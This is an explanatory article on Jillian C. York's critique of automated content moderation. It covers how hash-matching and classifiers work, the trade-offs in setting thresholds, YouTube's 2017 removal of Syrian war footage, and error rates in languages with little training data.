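# Jillian C. York's critique of automated content moderation

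## Jillian York's work and how platforms remove posts automatically

Automated content moderation is the use of software to find posts that break a platform's rules and to remove, restrict or demote them, often before a person has reviewed them. Facebook, YouTube and the other large social media companies rely on it because people upload far more than staff could review. Since 2010, Jillian C. York, an American writer and activist, has studied how platforms take down speech. York is Director for International Freedom of Expression at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights organisation. York argues that this software removes a lot of lawful speech and that outsiders cannot check how much.

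### York's research and campaigning

York began working on the subject at Harvard's Berkman Center for Internet & Society. According to her EFF staff biography, *Jillian C. York*, she coordinated the work of the OpenNet Initiative there, a project that tracked how governments filter the internet. *Policing Content in the Quasi-Public Sphere* (York, 2010), one of her papers for the project, examined how Facebook, YouTube, Flickr, Twitter and Blogger removed posts and closed accounts.

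Facebook already used a crude form of automation in 2010. It let users report one another with a click and did not explain what happened next. York hypothesized that enough reports disabled a profile automatically, with an employee perhaps reviewing it later. Two incidents that summer gave her hypothesis some support. Facebook blamed its "automated systems" for disabling a group called Boycott BP, and it gave a similar explanation when a post by the politician Sarah Palin disappeared after several users had allegedly reported it. York also found a Facebook group whose apparent purpose was to report the profiles of Arab atheists until Facebook closed them. These cases are anecdotes, and York presented them as such, but they point to a real weakness in mechanical rules, which hostile users can trigger on purpose.

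In 2011, York moved to EFF and co-wrote a report on account deactivation and content removal with Newland, Nolan and colleagues. *Social Media and the Activist Toolkit* (Youmans and York, 2012) describes four cases in which the commercial interests of platform owners clashed with what activists needed from the sites.

In November 2015 EFF and Visualizing Impact, a data journalism collective, launched Onlinecensorship.org, a site where users could report takedowns of their own posts and accounts. York founded it with Ramzi Jaber. According to EFF, the two acted after a post supporting a "Freedom for Palestine" project disappeared from the band Coldplay's Facebook page. The post had drawn nearly 7,000 comments, most of them favourable, but several users had reported it as "abusive". Most companies published little about what they removed under their own rules, so asking affected users was one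 of the few ways to find out.

York's book *Silicon Values* (2021) is a history of how the large platforms came to govern expression. York explained the title in *Jillian C. York Thinks Fighting Censorship Needs Platform Accountability*, an interview with the podcast Reimagining the Internet. "Silicon values" are the beliefs of the small, privileged group who run the companies. In York's view, they match neither American values, which rest on the First Amendment, nor the universal human rights that much of the world adheres to.

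### What York claims

York has written much of the case against automated removal with Corynne McSherry, an EFF colleague, and it comes down to four claims.

In *The moderation of extremist content is prone to error, causing real-world harm*, York (2022) argues that rules against terrorist material often erase human rights documentation, counterspeech and art along with the propaganda. The best-known case is YouTube's removal of Syrian war footage. In April 2020, when the pandemic had sent human moderators home, York and McSherry also wrote for EFF that automated technology "can't read nuance in speech the way humans can" and barely works at all in some languages.

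The remaining two criticisms concern secrecy and appeals. In *Content moderation is broken. Let us count the ways*, a post for EFF, York and McSherry (2019) warned that replacing moderators with AI could make an already secretive process more so, and that "false positives may never see the light of day". (A false positive is a post that the system wrongly marks as breaking a rule.) They also called appeals broken, noting that users complained theirs went unanswered and that some of the newer and subtler penalties could not be appealed.

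Only the companies have the data that would show how much lawful speech is removed, and outsiders cannot check it, which is partly why the charge of over-removal relies so heavily on individual cases. York does not reject automated moderation outright. In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, a two-part post for EFF, York and McSherry (2026) grant that it can spare human moderators some horrific material, and their argument is now about the conditions for its use.

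### Known files: hash-matching

Suppose someone films the aftermath of an air strike and uploads the video to a large platform. Before the video appears, the platform's software can compute a hash of it, a short string of data that identifies the file, and compare it with the hashes of files the company has already banned.

The cryptographic hashes that security engineers use to verify software would not work for recognising altered copies of an image. Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach explain in *Algorithmic content moderation* (2020) that changing the colour of a single pixel gives an image a completely different cryptographic hash, so a watermark or a slight crop would defeat the check. Platforms instead use perceptual hashing, which builds the hash from features that a person would notice, such as the corners in an image or the sound frequencies over the course of a recording. Similar files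 then have similar hashes, so the software can look for near matches. Someone could exploit this tolerance by doctoring an image that appears to show banned material until its hash equals that of a harmless picture, such as the Coca-Cola logo. If a company then added that hash to its database, the system would start flagging the logo.

The best-known tool of this kind is PhotoDNA. *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (Kayyali, 2025) recounts that Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed it in 2009 to detect child sexual abuse imagery. By York's account, this was relatively easy to automate because law enforcement already had a database of known images to match against. Farid later suggested using the technique on terrorist imagery, but companies showed little interest until the Islamic State (ISIS) became skilled at using social media.

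In 2016 several large companies announced a shared database of hashes of terrorist material, and in 2017 Facebook, Google, Twitter and Microsoft set up the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which maintains it. A company that finds a terrorist video can add its hash, and other members can check their own uploads against that hash without handling the original file. Thirteen companies were using the database by 2020, including Reddit, Snap and LinkedIn, though Gorwa and colleagues could not establish whether the newer members could add hashes or only use them. Each company applies its own definition of terrorist content when it finds a match. The forum published so little that Gorwa and colleagues had to infer much else, including that each hash probably carries a label for the relevant group or incident.

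Early announcements promised that a match would not lead to automatic removal. The response to the March 2019 attack on mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, showed that this was no longer always true. In the first 24 hours, people tried to upload the gunman's video to Facebook at least 1.5 million times, and Facebook blocked about 1.2 million of those attempts at upload. The company also added hashes of about 800 versions of the video to the shared database. Roughly 300,000 copies still got through, even though Facebook was trying to block a single known video.

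A match shows only that a file is the same, or nearly the same, as a banned one, not why someone posted it. The reason matters because Facebook's rules have traditionally allowed terrorist imagery in reputable news reports and in posts that condemn the group.

### New files: classifiers

The air strike video is new, so no database contains its hash. The platform can still run it through a classifier, a machine-learning model that scores how likely a post is to belong to some category. In York's example, a company like YouTube might train the algorithm on a large set of videos that the company defines as extremist, many of them from ISIS. The usual method, supervised learning, also includes acceptable videos in the training data and labels every example. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as often as possible.

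The trained model relies on statistical patterns that may have little to do with the legal definition of terrorism. If most of the extremist examples contain gunfire, rubble and Arabic captions, and few of the acceptable ones do, those features will raise the score. Nobody wrote that rule, and York notes that people usually cannot tell from the finished model why it made a mistake. In the podcast interview, York said that telling a ball from a square is easy to automate because the two categories are distinct, but platforms apply the same yes-or-no treatment to things that come in degrees.

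Text classifiers have a longer history. Early filters searched for words on a blacklist, so they also flagged innocent words that contained swear words. Later systems learned from thousands of comments that human reviewers had marked as abusive or acceptable. At first these systems counted words without regard to their order, and later they represented each word by the words that usually appear near it.

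In 2018, Facebook gave an unusually clear account of how it used the scores. Its tool estimated how likely a post was to violate the terrorism policy, and posts with higher scores were placed nearer the front of the queue for specialist reviewers. The tool removed a post automatically only when its confidence was so high that Facebook expected it to be more accurate than those reviewers. Gorwa and colleagues found this claim strange, since one would expect the reviewers to supply the right answers. But a company could test such a claim by having experts examine a sample slowly, then comparing both the tool's and the hurried reviewers' decisions with theirs. Gorwa and colleagues could not find out whether anyone audited such systems, or what rate of false positives the companies considered acceptable. Facebook reported that it removed 1.9 million pieces of ISIS and al-Qaeda content in the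 first quarter of 2018 and more than 7 million in the second, but these totals don't show how many of the removals were correct.

### Setting the threshold

The company has to choose a threshold score above which the platform removes a post or sends it to a reviewer. That choice determines which mistakes the platform will make.

Suppose users upload a million videos in a day, 1,000 of them actually break the rule on terrorist propaganda, and the platform removes every video above the threshold.

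| Threshold | Violations removed | Violations missed | Lawful videos removed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 900 | 100 | 2,100 | 30% | 90% |
| 0.95 | 600 | 400 | 150 | 80% | 60% |

Precision is the share of flagged posts that break the rule, and recall is the share of all violations that the system catches. Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.95 saves 1,950 lawful videos from removal, possibly including the footage of the air strike, but leaves 300 more pieces of propaganda online. With the same classifier, the company cannot have the first result without the second. Testing cannot determine how many missed violations the company should accept to prevent one wrongful removal, because that is a question about values.

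The example also shows why Kayyali warns against taking a claim of "99% accurate" at face value. At the lower threshold, the system classifies 99.8% of the million videos correctly, even though seven in ten of its removals are wrong. A system that removed nothing would have a higher accuracy, 99.9%.

Companies adjust the thresholds at which their filters remove posts. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta, Facebook's parent company, would require "much higher confidence" before its filters took content down, and would wait for user reports on less serious violations. Other things being equal, that means fewer false positives and more missed violations. But changing the threshold does not fix a classifier that separates the categories badly. *Governing Online Speech* (Douek, 2021) reports that during the pandemic Facebook's systems over-enforced a ban on mask advertisements and caught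 people involved with hand-sewn masks for medical workers, while scammers' mask advertisements got through. A lower threshold would have caught more of both groups.

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can also be used to moderate posts. An ordinary classifier learns a rule from labelled examples, whereas a language model can apply a written rule supplied along with the post, so a company can change the policy by editing the text instead of labelling thousands of new examples. Meta said in January 2025 that it had begun using such models for a "second opinion" on some content before acting. Kayyali reports that some researchers expect these models to apply many policies at once more accurately than older tools, but cautions that they can reproduce and amplify social biases.

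### Removal, review and appeal

If the air strike video scores very high, the platform may remove it at once. If the score is middling, the platform may send the video to a human reviewer. It can also put a warning screen over the video, show it to fewer people or suspend the account. A video with a low score stays up, but any viewer can flag it, which may send it to a reviewer.

A wrongful removal can also spread to other platforms. If the company adds the video's hash to the GIFCT database, other members may block copies that their own classifiers would have allowed. York makes this point about any error in the database, and adds that outsiders do not know how many of its entries were chosen by people and how many by machines.

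Notice and appeal protect users whose posts are removed. In 2018 EFF, other organisations and academics drew up the Santa Clara Principles, minimum standards under which companies should tell users when they restrict a post, offer an appeal and publish figures on what they remove. Techdirt's *Rights Groups Demand Facebook Set Up Real Due Process Around Content Moderation* reports that rights groups pressed Facebook for more specific commitments. They wanted each notice to name the rule in question and explain how Facebook had detected the post, and they wanted a new person to decide the appeal.

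York found that in 2010 Facebook did not tell people it had disabled their accounts, and they discovered it when they tried to log in. *Unfriending Censorship* (Anderson, Stender et al., 2016), which York co-wrote, gave the first figures from Onlinecensorship.org. It analysed 161 usable reports from users over four months. Only four users had got a post or account restored, and almost fifty said they had received no response. The users chose to write in and were mostly from English-speaking countries, and the report does not claim to represent takedowns in general. Its figures also do not isolate the effect of software, and more users blamed flags from other people than blamed algorithms.

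## YouTube's 2017 removal of Syrian war footage

In the summer of 2017, YouTube began using a new classifier to find extremist videos, and within weeks channels documenting the Syrian civil war were disappearing from the site. Nobody disputes that YouTube took down footage it should have kept, but it is harder to establish how much footage that was and how much of the removal the classifier caused.

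### War footage before the classifier

YouTube was removing human rights footage years before it had the classifier. In 2007 it closed the account of an Egyptian activist who had posted 181 videos, some showing police brutality. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* reports that after the American press covered the story, YouTube restored the account and explained that "the context was not apparent".

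YouTube was more tolerant during the Arab uprisings of 2011. Its rules prohibited explicit violence, but its news manager told Plesser (2011) that it was making an exception for news from the Middle East. That year it still mistakenly blocked a video of the mutilated body of Hamza Ali al-Khateeb, a 13-year-old whom the Syrian government had allegedly tortured to death, and restored it after a journalist asked about it. The Nation's *YouTube Reinstates Blocked Video of Child Allegedly Tortured in Syria* reported that York, who had recently joined EFF, thought YouTube "does a good job at keeping graphic violence up when there's context". She had helped activists recover videos by adding context on appeal, but she thought it often took a high-level complaint to get the company's attention.

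Time's *What Should Social-Media Sites Do About Syria's Savage War Videos?* describes how YouTube in 2013 still relied on users to flag videos, which staff, including Arabic speakers, then judged. Staff left up a clip of a rebel commander biting into a dead enemy's organs, but put it behind a warning and an age check. Both sides in the war abused the flagging system by reporting each other's channels. According to Arab News' *History of Syria’s war at risk as YouTube reins in content* (2017), the videos lost in these campaigns included footage of a 2013 chemical attack near Damascus.

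Meanwhile, ISIS was uploading a lot of propaganda, and governments wanted it removed. Advertisers added to the pressure in March 2017, after The Times of London found ads for the British government and large companies running beside extremist videos. The government suspended its YouTube advertising, as Fortune's *British Government Halts YouTube Ads After Some Appear Next to Extremist Videos* (2017) reported. Over 250 firms, including HSBC and McDonald's, also withdrew theirs, according to International Business Times' *Major brands continue to distance themselves from Google's YouTube*.

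### The summer of 2017

In June Google, YouTube's owner, promised new "content classifiers" to find and remove terrorist videos faster. Google's *Four steps we’re taking today to fight terrorism online* says that video analysis had already found more than half of the terrorism-related content the company had removed in the previous six months. Google also acknowledged that the same clip could be news if the BBC broadcast it and glorification if someone else uploaded it.

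On 1 August YouTube published early results in *An update on our commitment to fight terror content online*. It reported that more than 75 percent of the videos it had removed for violent extremism over the previous month came down before any user flagged them. This figure does not measure whether the removals were correct. YouTube also said that machine learning had more than doubled the number of videos it removed for violent extremism.

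By then, groups that documented the war were getting warnings about videos they had posted years earlier. YouTube temporarily removed about a dozen videos from Airwars, a London organisation that tracks air strikes and the civilians they harm. Three were aerial videos that the Pentagon had released and showed nothing graphic, The New York Times reported in *YouTube removes videos showing atrocities in Syria* (2017). Copies of some Airwars videos stayed up on US Central Command's page, according to Middle East Eye's *YouTube AI deletes war crime videos as 'extremist material'* (2017).

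YouTube's penalty system increased the losses. YouTube could close a channel after three violations in three months, and because the new system was working through old uploads, a channel could receive all three almost at once. Closing a channel also removed all its other videos. The Qasioun News Agency, which had dozens of correspondents in Syria, temporarily lost more than 6,000 videos when YouTube closed its channel. The number of videos lost was therefore far larger than the number judged by a person or software.

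The Violations Documentation Center (VDC), which Syrian human rights advocates founded in 2011, lost a channel of over 32,000 videos. Kayyali and Althaibani described the case in *Vital Human Rights Evidence in Syria is Disappearing from YouTube*, written in August 2017 for WITNESS, which helps people use video to defend human rights. The VDC regained access to its channel with help from Syrian Archive, which preserves footage of the conflict, but the public still could not view it.

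The VDC had itself restricted access to the channel in 2014, after YouTube warned it about graphic content, so the public had probably lost access to the footage three years before YouTube introduced the classifier. In 2017 the VDC temporarily lost its own access too, which led it to leave the platform. Its director told Arab News that "we don't trust this platform anymore" for keeping evidence, and the group planned to build its own storage.

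### Were there 900 channels?

Accounts of the case often say that YouTube closed 900 channels. The Intercept's *YouTube and Facebook Are Removing Evidence of Atrocities* (2017) states, without giving a source, that the new system shut down "900 groups and individuals" almost overnight. A 2018 Fast Company article, summarised in the Benton Institute's *Erasing History*, says that about 900 Syria-related channels disappeared within a few days.

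The figure of 900 closed channels probably comes from a misunderstanding. In September 2017, Arab News reported that Hadi Al Khatib, co-founder of Syrian Archive, had reviewed around 900 groups and individuals and found that some 180 channels had closed since June. The figure of 180 is better supported, though it covers only three months and only the groups and individuals on his list.

By then, Al Khatib's team had recovered about 20 channels containing about 400,000 videos, and YouTube was still considering another 150,000. A single channel could account for most of such a total. The Shaam News Network's, which YouTube closed and reopened twice that summer, held nearly 400,000 videos.

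### What "Caught in the Net" counted

York returned to the case in a 2019 paper she wrote with Al Khatib and three others. *Caught in the Net* reports that at least 206,077 videos documenting rights violations became unavailable on YouTube between 2011 and May 2019. Of these, 381 documented air strikes on hospitals or other medical facilities. One missing video from 2012 showed Syrian government forces shelling the national hospital in Tafas with staff and patients inside.

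They found similar losses elsewhere. They list two videos from Yemen, one of the 2016 bombing of a large hall in Sana'a and one of an attack on camps for displaced people, and a video from Ukraine about military equipment that Russia had supplied to the Donbas. They attribute these losses to YouTube's moderation, but don't say which rule YouTube applied to each video or whether software had flagged it.

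The figure of 206,077 is weaker evidence against the classifier than it looks. The count starts six years before YouTube introduced the system, so it includes anything staff removed after user complaints in those years, such as videos that broke the ban on graphic violence. It probably also includes uploaders' own deletions. The number comes from Syrian Archive, and Human Rights Watch's *Video Unavailable* (2020) describes the missing items in that archive as taken down "either by platforms or by users themselves". Al Jaloud and colleagues give no breakdown.

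Uploaders do delete such evidence. The US-led coalition against ISIS posted a video of an air strike near Mosul that it said had destroyed a car-bomb factory. The strike had in fact hit two family homes and killed four people. The coalition removed the video in November 2016, after a journalist asked about it, and soon began taking down all its air strike videos.

But the count also excludes videos that YouTube wrongly removed and later restored, and the 400,000 restored in 2017 are nearly twice the count's total. It also excludes videos that Syrian Archive never knew about. As an estimate of wrongful automated removals, the number could be too high or too low. It does support the more modest claim that a large body of documentation is no longer where people put it. The phrase "made unavailable" is accurate, but the figure appears under a heading about "YouTube censorship", which goes further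 than the data.

Al Jaloud and colleagues also write that YouTube used automated flagging to terminate "thousands" of Syrian channels, more than ten times the number Al Khatib had counted in 2017. Later closures might explain some of the difference, but the paper includes no list or count of the channels.

### Who made the mistakes?

YouTube admitted that some of the removals were wrong. A spokeswoman said in CNN's *YouTube and Syria* that, given the number of videos on the site, "sometimes we make the wrong call," and that the company acts quickly to reinstate a video once someone points out the mistake. YouTube had given The Nation the same sentence in 2011, when users rather than a classifier flagged videos.

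YouTube restored many of the videos, but having contacts helped. Al Khatib told The Intercept that his team would vet a Syrian media group and send its case to YouTube, but the restored material would disappear again a few days later. A manager at Qasioun repeatedly used the site's help button and got no reply. Some uploaders had died in the war and could not appeal. Others could appeal only once per violation, according to the Syria Justice and Accountability Centre's *The Responsibility of Technology Companies*. If they lost, they had to wait 60 days before appealing against any later strike.

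The company also said in its defence that its systems had "in many cases" proved more accurate than humans at flagging videos that needed removal, but it published no error rates. The human standard may have been low, because Google had said in June that many user flags were inaccurate, whereas its trusted expert flaggers were right over 90 percent of the time. The systems could therefore have been more accurate than ordinary users and still have often been wrong.

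YouTube's third defence, that people made the decisions about videos, matters most for York's argument. A spokeswoman told Middle East Eye that "it's not that machines are striking videos", explaining that the software flagged them and trained specialists made the decisions. The company was less definite with The New York Times, which reported that most videos still went to a person but that the technology might remove some automatically. In *An update on our commitment to fight violent extremist content online*, published later, YouTube again said that the system sent flagged videos for human review.

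If that is right, people approved most of the wrongful removals. The classifier still played a large part because it chose which videos they reviewed. Without it, they might never have re-examined a three-year-old Airwars video. But any reviewer who watched the Pentagon's footage should have seen that it contained nothing graphic. Either the reviewers were careless or hurried, or the software removed those videos without them, and outsiders cannot know which.

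Some removals may have followed YouTube's rules. The spokeswoman suggested that much of the material could have violated them all along, and that the company had only just noticed. At least one appeal fits that explanation. After a second review, YouTube upheld its removal of a Middle East Eye video that appeared to show Egyptian soldiers carrying out extrajudicial killings. A more accurate classifier would not have saved such a video, since the problem was the rule or how staff understood it.

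The events of 2017 are good evidence that YouTube removed valuable lawful speech and did not explain its decisions clearly to outsiders. They are weaker evidence that software is worse than people at interpreting context, because both were involved in the removals.

### How much evidence has gone

Syrian Archive measures losses by comparing its own saved copies of posts with what is still online, according to Rudaw. This is more systematic than collecting complaints, but it shows only that a post is missing, not who removed it or why. Software alone may account for some of the later losses, because YouTube announced on 16 March 2020 that its automated systems would start removing some content without human review during the pandemic.

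In April 2020, Human Rights Watch similarly checked the Facebook, Twitter and YouTube posts that its reports since 2007 had linked to as evidence of abuses. Of at least 5,396 posts, 619 were no longer accessible. The error messages rarely explained why, and some uploaders may have deleted their posts or made them private. Mnemonic, the parent organisation of Syrian Archive, also ran a Yemeni archive, which had lost a smaller share of its YouTube videos than the Syrian one.

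| Collection | Date of check | Posts missing | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts cited by Human Rights Watch | April 2020 | 619 of 5,396 | 11% |
| Syrian Archive, YouTube videos | June 2020 | 361,061 of 1,748,358 | 21% |
| Yemeni Archive, YouTube videos | June 2020 | 61,236 of 444,199 | 14% |

In March 2021, Rudaw reported that almost a quarter of Syrian Archive's collection was no longer on YouTube. This is the latest available figure for Syria, and it is too old to show how YouTube's current systems treat war footage.

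### Why courts need the videos

In August 2017, while YouTube was removing the Syrian channels, the International Criminal Court (ICC) issued an arrest warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander. The court accused him of murder as a war crime over the killing of 33 people in and around Benghazi. The warrant rested largely on seven videos from social media, some of which his own unit had posted. According to Human Rights Watch, this was the first time such videos had played a key part in triggering an ICC investigation into a particular series of alleged crimes.

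The investigators had an unusual advantage because they were following the killings as they happened and could save the videos. The ICC normally starts investigating years later. It also has no power to search an American company's servers, so it depends heavily on material that is publicly available or that someone else has kept.

National courts have used YouTube videos as evidence. Haisam Omar Sakhanh, a former Syrian rebel on trial in Sweden, said that the prisoners he helped to shoot had been sentenced to death after a lengthy trial. The prosecutor, Henrik Attorps, found YouTube videos of Sakhanh in the battle that preceded the killings and obtained their upload times. Together with Facebook posts, these showed that no more than 48 hours had passed between the announcement of the attack and the execution. The court sentenced Sakhanh to life in prison.

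Neither case depended on a video that YouTube removed in 2017, and no prosecution is known to have failed because of those removals. The removals could still harm future cases, especially where YouTube had the only copy of a video.

The most useful evidence can also be the hardest to justify keeping online. Killers sometimes film their own faces, and YouTube's *Violent or graphic content policies* now prohibit footage filmed by perpetrators of deadly events if it shows weapons or injured victims, though documentary and educational uses may be exempt. Attorps told The Intercept that removing such material worried him as a prosecutor, "but as a citizen, I'm a bit relieved".

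Human Rights Watch proposes that companies preserve the content they remove and that an independent body store it for investigators. US law already has a similar requirement for child sexual abuse imagery, which companies must report to a national centre and preserve for a set period. Such an archive would protect evidence even when a removal was justified, but it would not restore the audiences that the VDC and Qasioun lost.

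## Why automated systems remove lawful speech

Software and human reviewers both contributed to the Syrian removals, so that case alone cannot show why automated systems make mistakes. York's explanation has changed little since July 2017, when she, Sophia Cope and Jeremy Gillula wrote for EFF that companies should not let AI censor users until they could prove it was accurate, reliable and adaptable. York argues that software is bad at judging context and at applying categories that people dispute. The three also warned in 2017 that a trained system falls behind as people change how they talk. York has since added that software does worse in languages with few labelled examples.

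### One picture, several meanings

In 2017, a journalist from the United Arab Emirates posted a photograph of Hassan Nasrallah, then leader of the Lebanese party and armed group Hezbollah, with a rainbow Pride flag laid over it. The post was a comment on Hezbollah's popularity with part of the political left despite its lack of support for LGBTQ rights. Facebook's rules allowed satire, but the company removed the image and temporarily banned the journalist.

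The same photograph could appear in a news report or on a recruitment poster. York argues that a classifier would miss the joke unless it had been trained to notice the flag. The case doesn't test that prediction, because EFF's 2017 post blames Facebook's human moderators for the removal. They had seconds to decide and were under orders to take down most images of designated terrorist leaders, of whom Facebook listed more than 600. Software applying the same rule would probably have removed the picture too, and would have found copies that no user had reported.

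The other well-known case from that year is even weaker evidence about machines. Facebook deleted a group called "Independence for Chechnya!" under its ban on terrorist and criminal organisations, although its own training manuals listed the Chechen separatist republic as "not violating". The company admitted the error. A program that looked up the name in those manuals would have left the group up. Al Jaloud and colleagues use both cases to argue that machines cannot consistently tell activism and satire from extremism, but they do not show that a machine made either decision.

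Hosam El Sokkari's case is better evidence that software can misread criticism, although human reviewers made the same mistake. In 2020 El Sokkari, a former head of BBC Arabic, found that he could not livestream on Facebook because of a three-year-old post in Egyptian Arabic criticising a conservative Muslim cleric. WIRED's *Facebook Is Everywhere; Its Moderation Is Nowhere Close* (2021) reports that algorithms flagged the post as promoting terrorism and that human reviewers agreed. An internal investigation later found that staff who reviewed a set of his posts had wrongly acted against them 90 percent of the time.

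### Categories that people dispute

Labelling a video as terrorist requires a definition of terrorism, and governments have never agreed on one. York points out that the American, European and United Nations lists of terrorist organisations differ substantially. A former Meta employee told Mona Elswah, a researcher at the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American digital rights group, that Meta built its own list mostly by combining those of the United States, the European Union and Britain. The employee said "the bias you're seeing there" came from those lists (Elswah, 2024, *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media*).

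The United States lists Hezbollah as a terrorist organization, while some other countries distinguish its political wing from its military one. York told Reimagining the Internet that people in Lebanon therefore cannot always discuss a party that matters in their own politics. American sanctions stop platforms from hosting certain groups, such as Iran's Revolutionary Guard, but no law stops individuals from debating the Guard's merits. If a company labels all such debate as support for terrorism, a classifier could score perfectly against those labels and still remove a great deal of lawful speech.

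York's other example is the ban on female nipples. Facebook's rules treat bodies as male or female, which York rejects because she regards gender as a spectrum. Her book follows a trans woman who documented her transition on Instagram, and York asks when the company decided that she was a woman. Training an automated system on more pictures cannot answer that question. York would prefer to let each user decide whether to see nudity, which would at least limit the effect of a company's choice to the people who accept it.

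Automated systems also make errors about nudity when the rules are reasonably clear. In 2020 Instagram's software removed a Brazilian user's post about the symptoms of breast cancer, although the rules allowed nipples in posts that raised awareness of the disease. The case went to the Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts that Meta funds.

### Languages with few labelled examples

For many languages, companies have few labelled examples to train a classifier on. Researchers call these languages "low-resource", even if many people speak them. Maghrebi Arabic, spoken in Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia, has over 100 million speakers. They often write it in Latin letters and numerals and mix it with French in the same sentence. Some words also differ in meaning between countries. For example, *qar'a* means a bottle of water in Algeria and a pumpkin in Tunisia.

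Elswah interviewed 14 people, including six moderators and six current or former employees of the large platforms, and consulted researchers who build language software. Several researchers said that companies' suppliers hired annotators who did not speak Maghrebi dialects. If an annotator mislabels a Moroccan joke as a threat, the classifier learns the mistake and repeats it wherever similar words appear. Content creators told Elswah that Instagram instantly hid any comment containing "Allah Akbar", a phrase that Arabic speakers use in prayer and to express joy. A researcher at a social media company guessed that this happened because nobody involved in training the system knew how the phrase is used.

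Kiswahili, or Swahili, is an East African language with about 80 million speakers. *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025) found that outsourcing firms moderating Kiswahili content mostly hired Kenyans, partly to avoid dealing with visas. As a result, Kenyans judged posts from Tanzania without always knowing the local context. The same workers increasingly label data for automated systems. JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform, instead assigns moderators to content from their own countries and relies less on software, but it has only three million users.

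Poor coverage of a language can also leave posts up. Some Quechua speakers in South America told the CDT researchers that they posted in Quechua instead of Spanish because platforms often failed to moderate it. Whether a weak system removes too much or too little depends on how the company uses it.

York sat on the advisory committee for both CDT reports, so they are not fully independent support for her view. The reports draw on interviews, focus groups and surveys, and they explain how a classifier might go wrong in these languages without measuring how often one does. About 41 percent of the Maghrebi users whom Elswah surveyed said a platform had removed or restricted their content, but that figure does not distinguish wrongful removals from justified ones, or decisions made by software from those made by staff. For *Think Outside the Data*, Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) interviewed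 22 AI experts about the same four languages and concluded that more data would not be enough, partly because developers design their tools around English.

For *Who Should Set the Standards?*, a study of the 2021 fighting between Israel and the Palestinians, researchers collected 448 Arabic posts that Facebook had deleted and asked Arab annotators to judge them against Facebook's rules (Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen, 2025). More than half should have stayed up, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Deleted posts on Middle East conflict broke no rules*. The sample includes only deleted posts that the researchers could obtain, so it gives no error rate for Facebook as a whole, and the study does not separate deletions made by software from others.

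A review of the same period by the consultancy BSR found that Meta's classifier for hostile speech in Arabic worked poorly and that Meta had no equivalent for Hebrew, The Intercept (2022) reported. Palestinian users therefore faced an automated check that Israelis writing in Hebrew did not.

### Speech that changes after training

Cope, York and Gillula argued that even an accurate classifier would become less accurate over time. Terrorists would learn to avoid the words that gave them away. Ordinary people could also start using language the system had learned to remove, for example by repeating a terrorist group's slogan to ridicule it.

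Many users in the Maghreb believe that platforms suppress posts about Palestine, so they write Arabic without its dots, add spaces inside words, or use a watermelon emoji for the Palestinian flag. Linguists and users call this "algospeak". Companies respond by retraining their models, and a researcher told Elswah that users have to keep inventing new forms before the models learn to detect the current ones. Retraining can also put lawful speech at risk, because a system that associates the watermelon with banned posts may start to flag harmless ones that contain it.

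Retraining also requires fresh labels. An internal Facebook document from 2019 estimated that a hate speech classifier for one market needed 4,000 human reviews a day. An employee asked whether the number would shrink as the systems improved, and a colleague said no, comparing the algorithms to schoolchildren who need teachers. A company can afford these reviews more easily for English than for Quechua, so the languages with the least data are also likely to have the most outdated classifiers.

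### Why a good classifier can still be mostly wrong

Even a classifier with a very low error rate can produce more wrong flags than correct ones if violations are rare. In a hypothetical example, users upload 10 million posts, of which 1,000 break a rule. The classifier catches 95 percent of the violations and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everything else. That gives 950 correct flags and 9,999 wrong ones, so only about 9 percent of the flagged posts break the rule.

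| System | Violations removed | Lawful posts removed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 950 | 9,999 | 9% |
| With a reviewer who is right 95% of the time | about 900 | 500 | 64% |
| With a reviewer who accepts half of the wrong flags | about 900 | 5,000 | 15% |

The careful reviewer correctly clears about 9,500 lawful posts and mistakenly clears about 50 violations. The third row is closer to El Sokkari's case, where the reviewers tended to agree with the software. It assumes that reviewers still recognise 95 percent of real violations, but that posts that confuse the classifier often confuse them too.

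The result depends largely on how rare violations are. If 100,000 of the 10 million posts broke the rule, the same classifier would have a precision of about 91 percent without a reviewer. Automation therefore suits common violations such as spam better than rare ones such as terrorist propaganda, even before anyone considers context.

The example also shows why companies want classifiers. The moderators CDT interviewed handled 700 to 1,000 items a day. At that rate, 11 to 16 people could check every flagged post, but checking all 10 million posts would take at least 10,000 people.

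In January 2025 Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the company had removed millions of pieces of content a day in December 2024, and that one or two in every ten of those removals may have been errors. The estimate covers all of Meta's rules and does not separate removals by software from removals by staff, so the error rate for Arabic posts about terrorism could be far higher. Meta was also announcing looser moderation at the time, which gave it a reason to stress its mistakes.

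### Where the 77 percent figure comes from

York and McSherry opened one of their July 2026 posts for EFF by writing that Meta's algorithms for detecting terrorist content had "incorrectly deleted nonviolent Arabic-language content 77 percent of the time", and that the whistleblower Frances Haugen had leaked this in 2020. Their date for the leak is wrong. The document is from December 2020, but Haugen gave her files to the Securities and Exchange Commission in the summer of 2021, according to New America's *Meta's Missteps* (2023), and newspapers reported on them that October.

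The reports also differ on who made the mistakes. WIRED, which reviewed the leaked files, attributes them to algorithms that "wrongly flag" Arabic posts. MPR News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021) attributes the same percentage to human moderators. York and McSherry's version is stronger than WIRED's because it describes posts being deleted, not just flagged.

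The percentage almost certainly means that 77 of every 100 flagged posts were harmless, a precision of 23 percent. It cannot mean that Facebook flagged 77 percent of all harmless Arabic posts, because the system would then have flagged most Arabic conversation on the site. WIRED's description of the result as "worse than a coin flip" is misleading, because flagging posts by coin toss in the illustrative example would give a precision of 0.01 percent. A system with 23 percent precision could be quite useful for choosing which posts reviewers look at, but it would be a terrible basis for deleting posts automatically.

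Facebook told WIRED that the figure was wrong and that it had seen no evidence of such poor performance, but it did not publish an alternative. Neither WIRED nor York and McSherry say how many posts Facebook's staff checked or how they chose them, so the figure is best read as an internal warning about one system in 2020.

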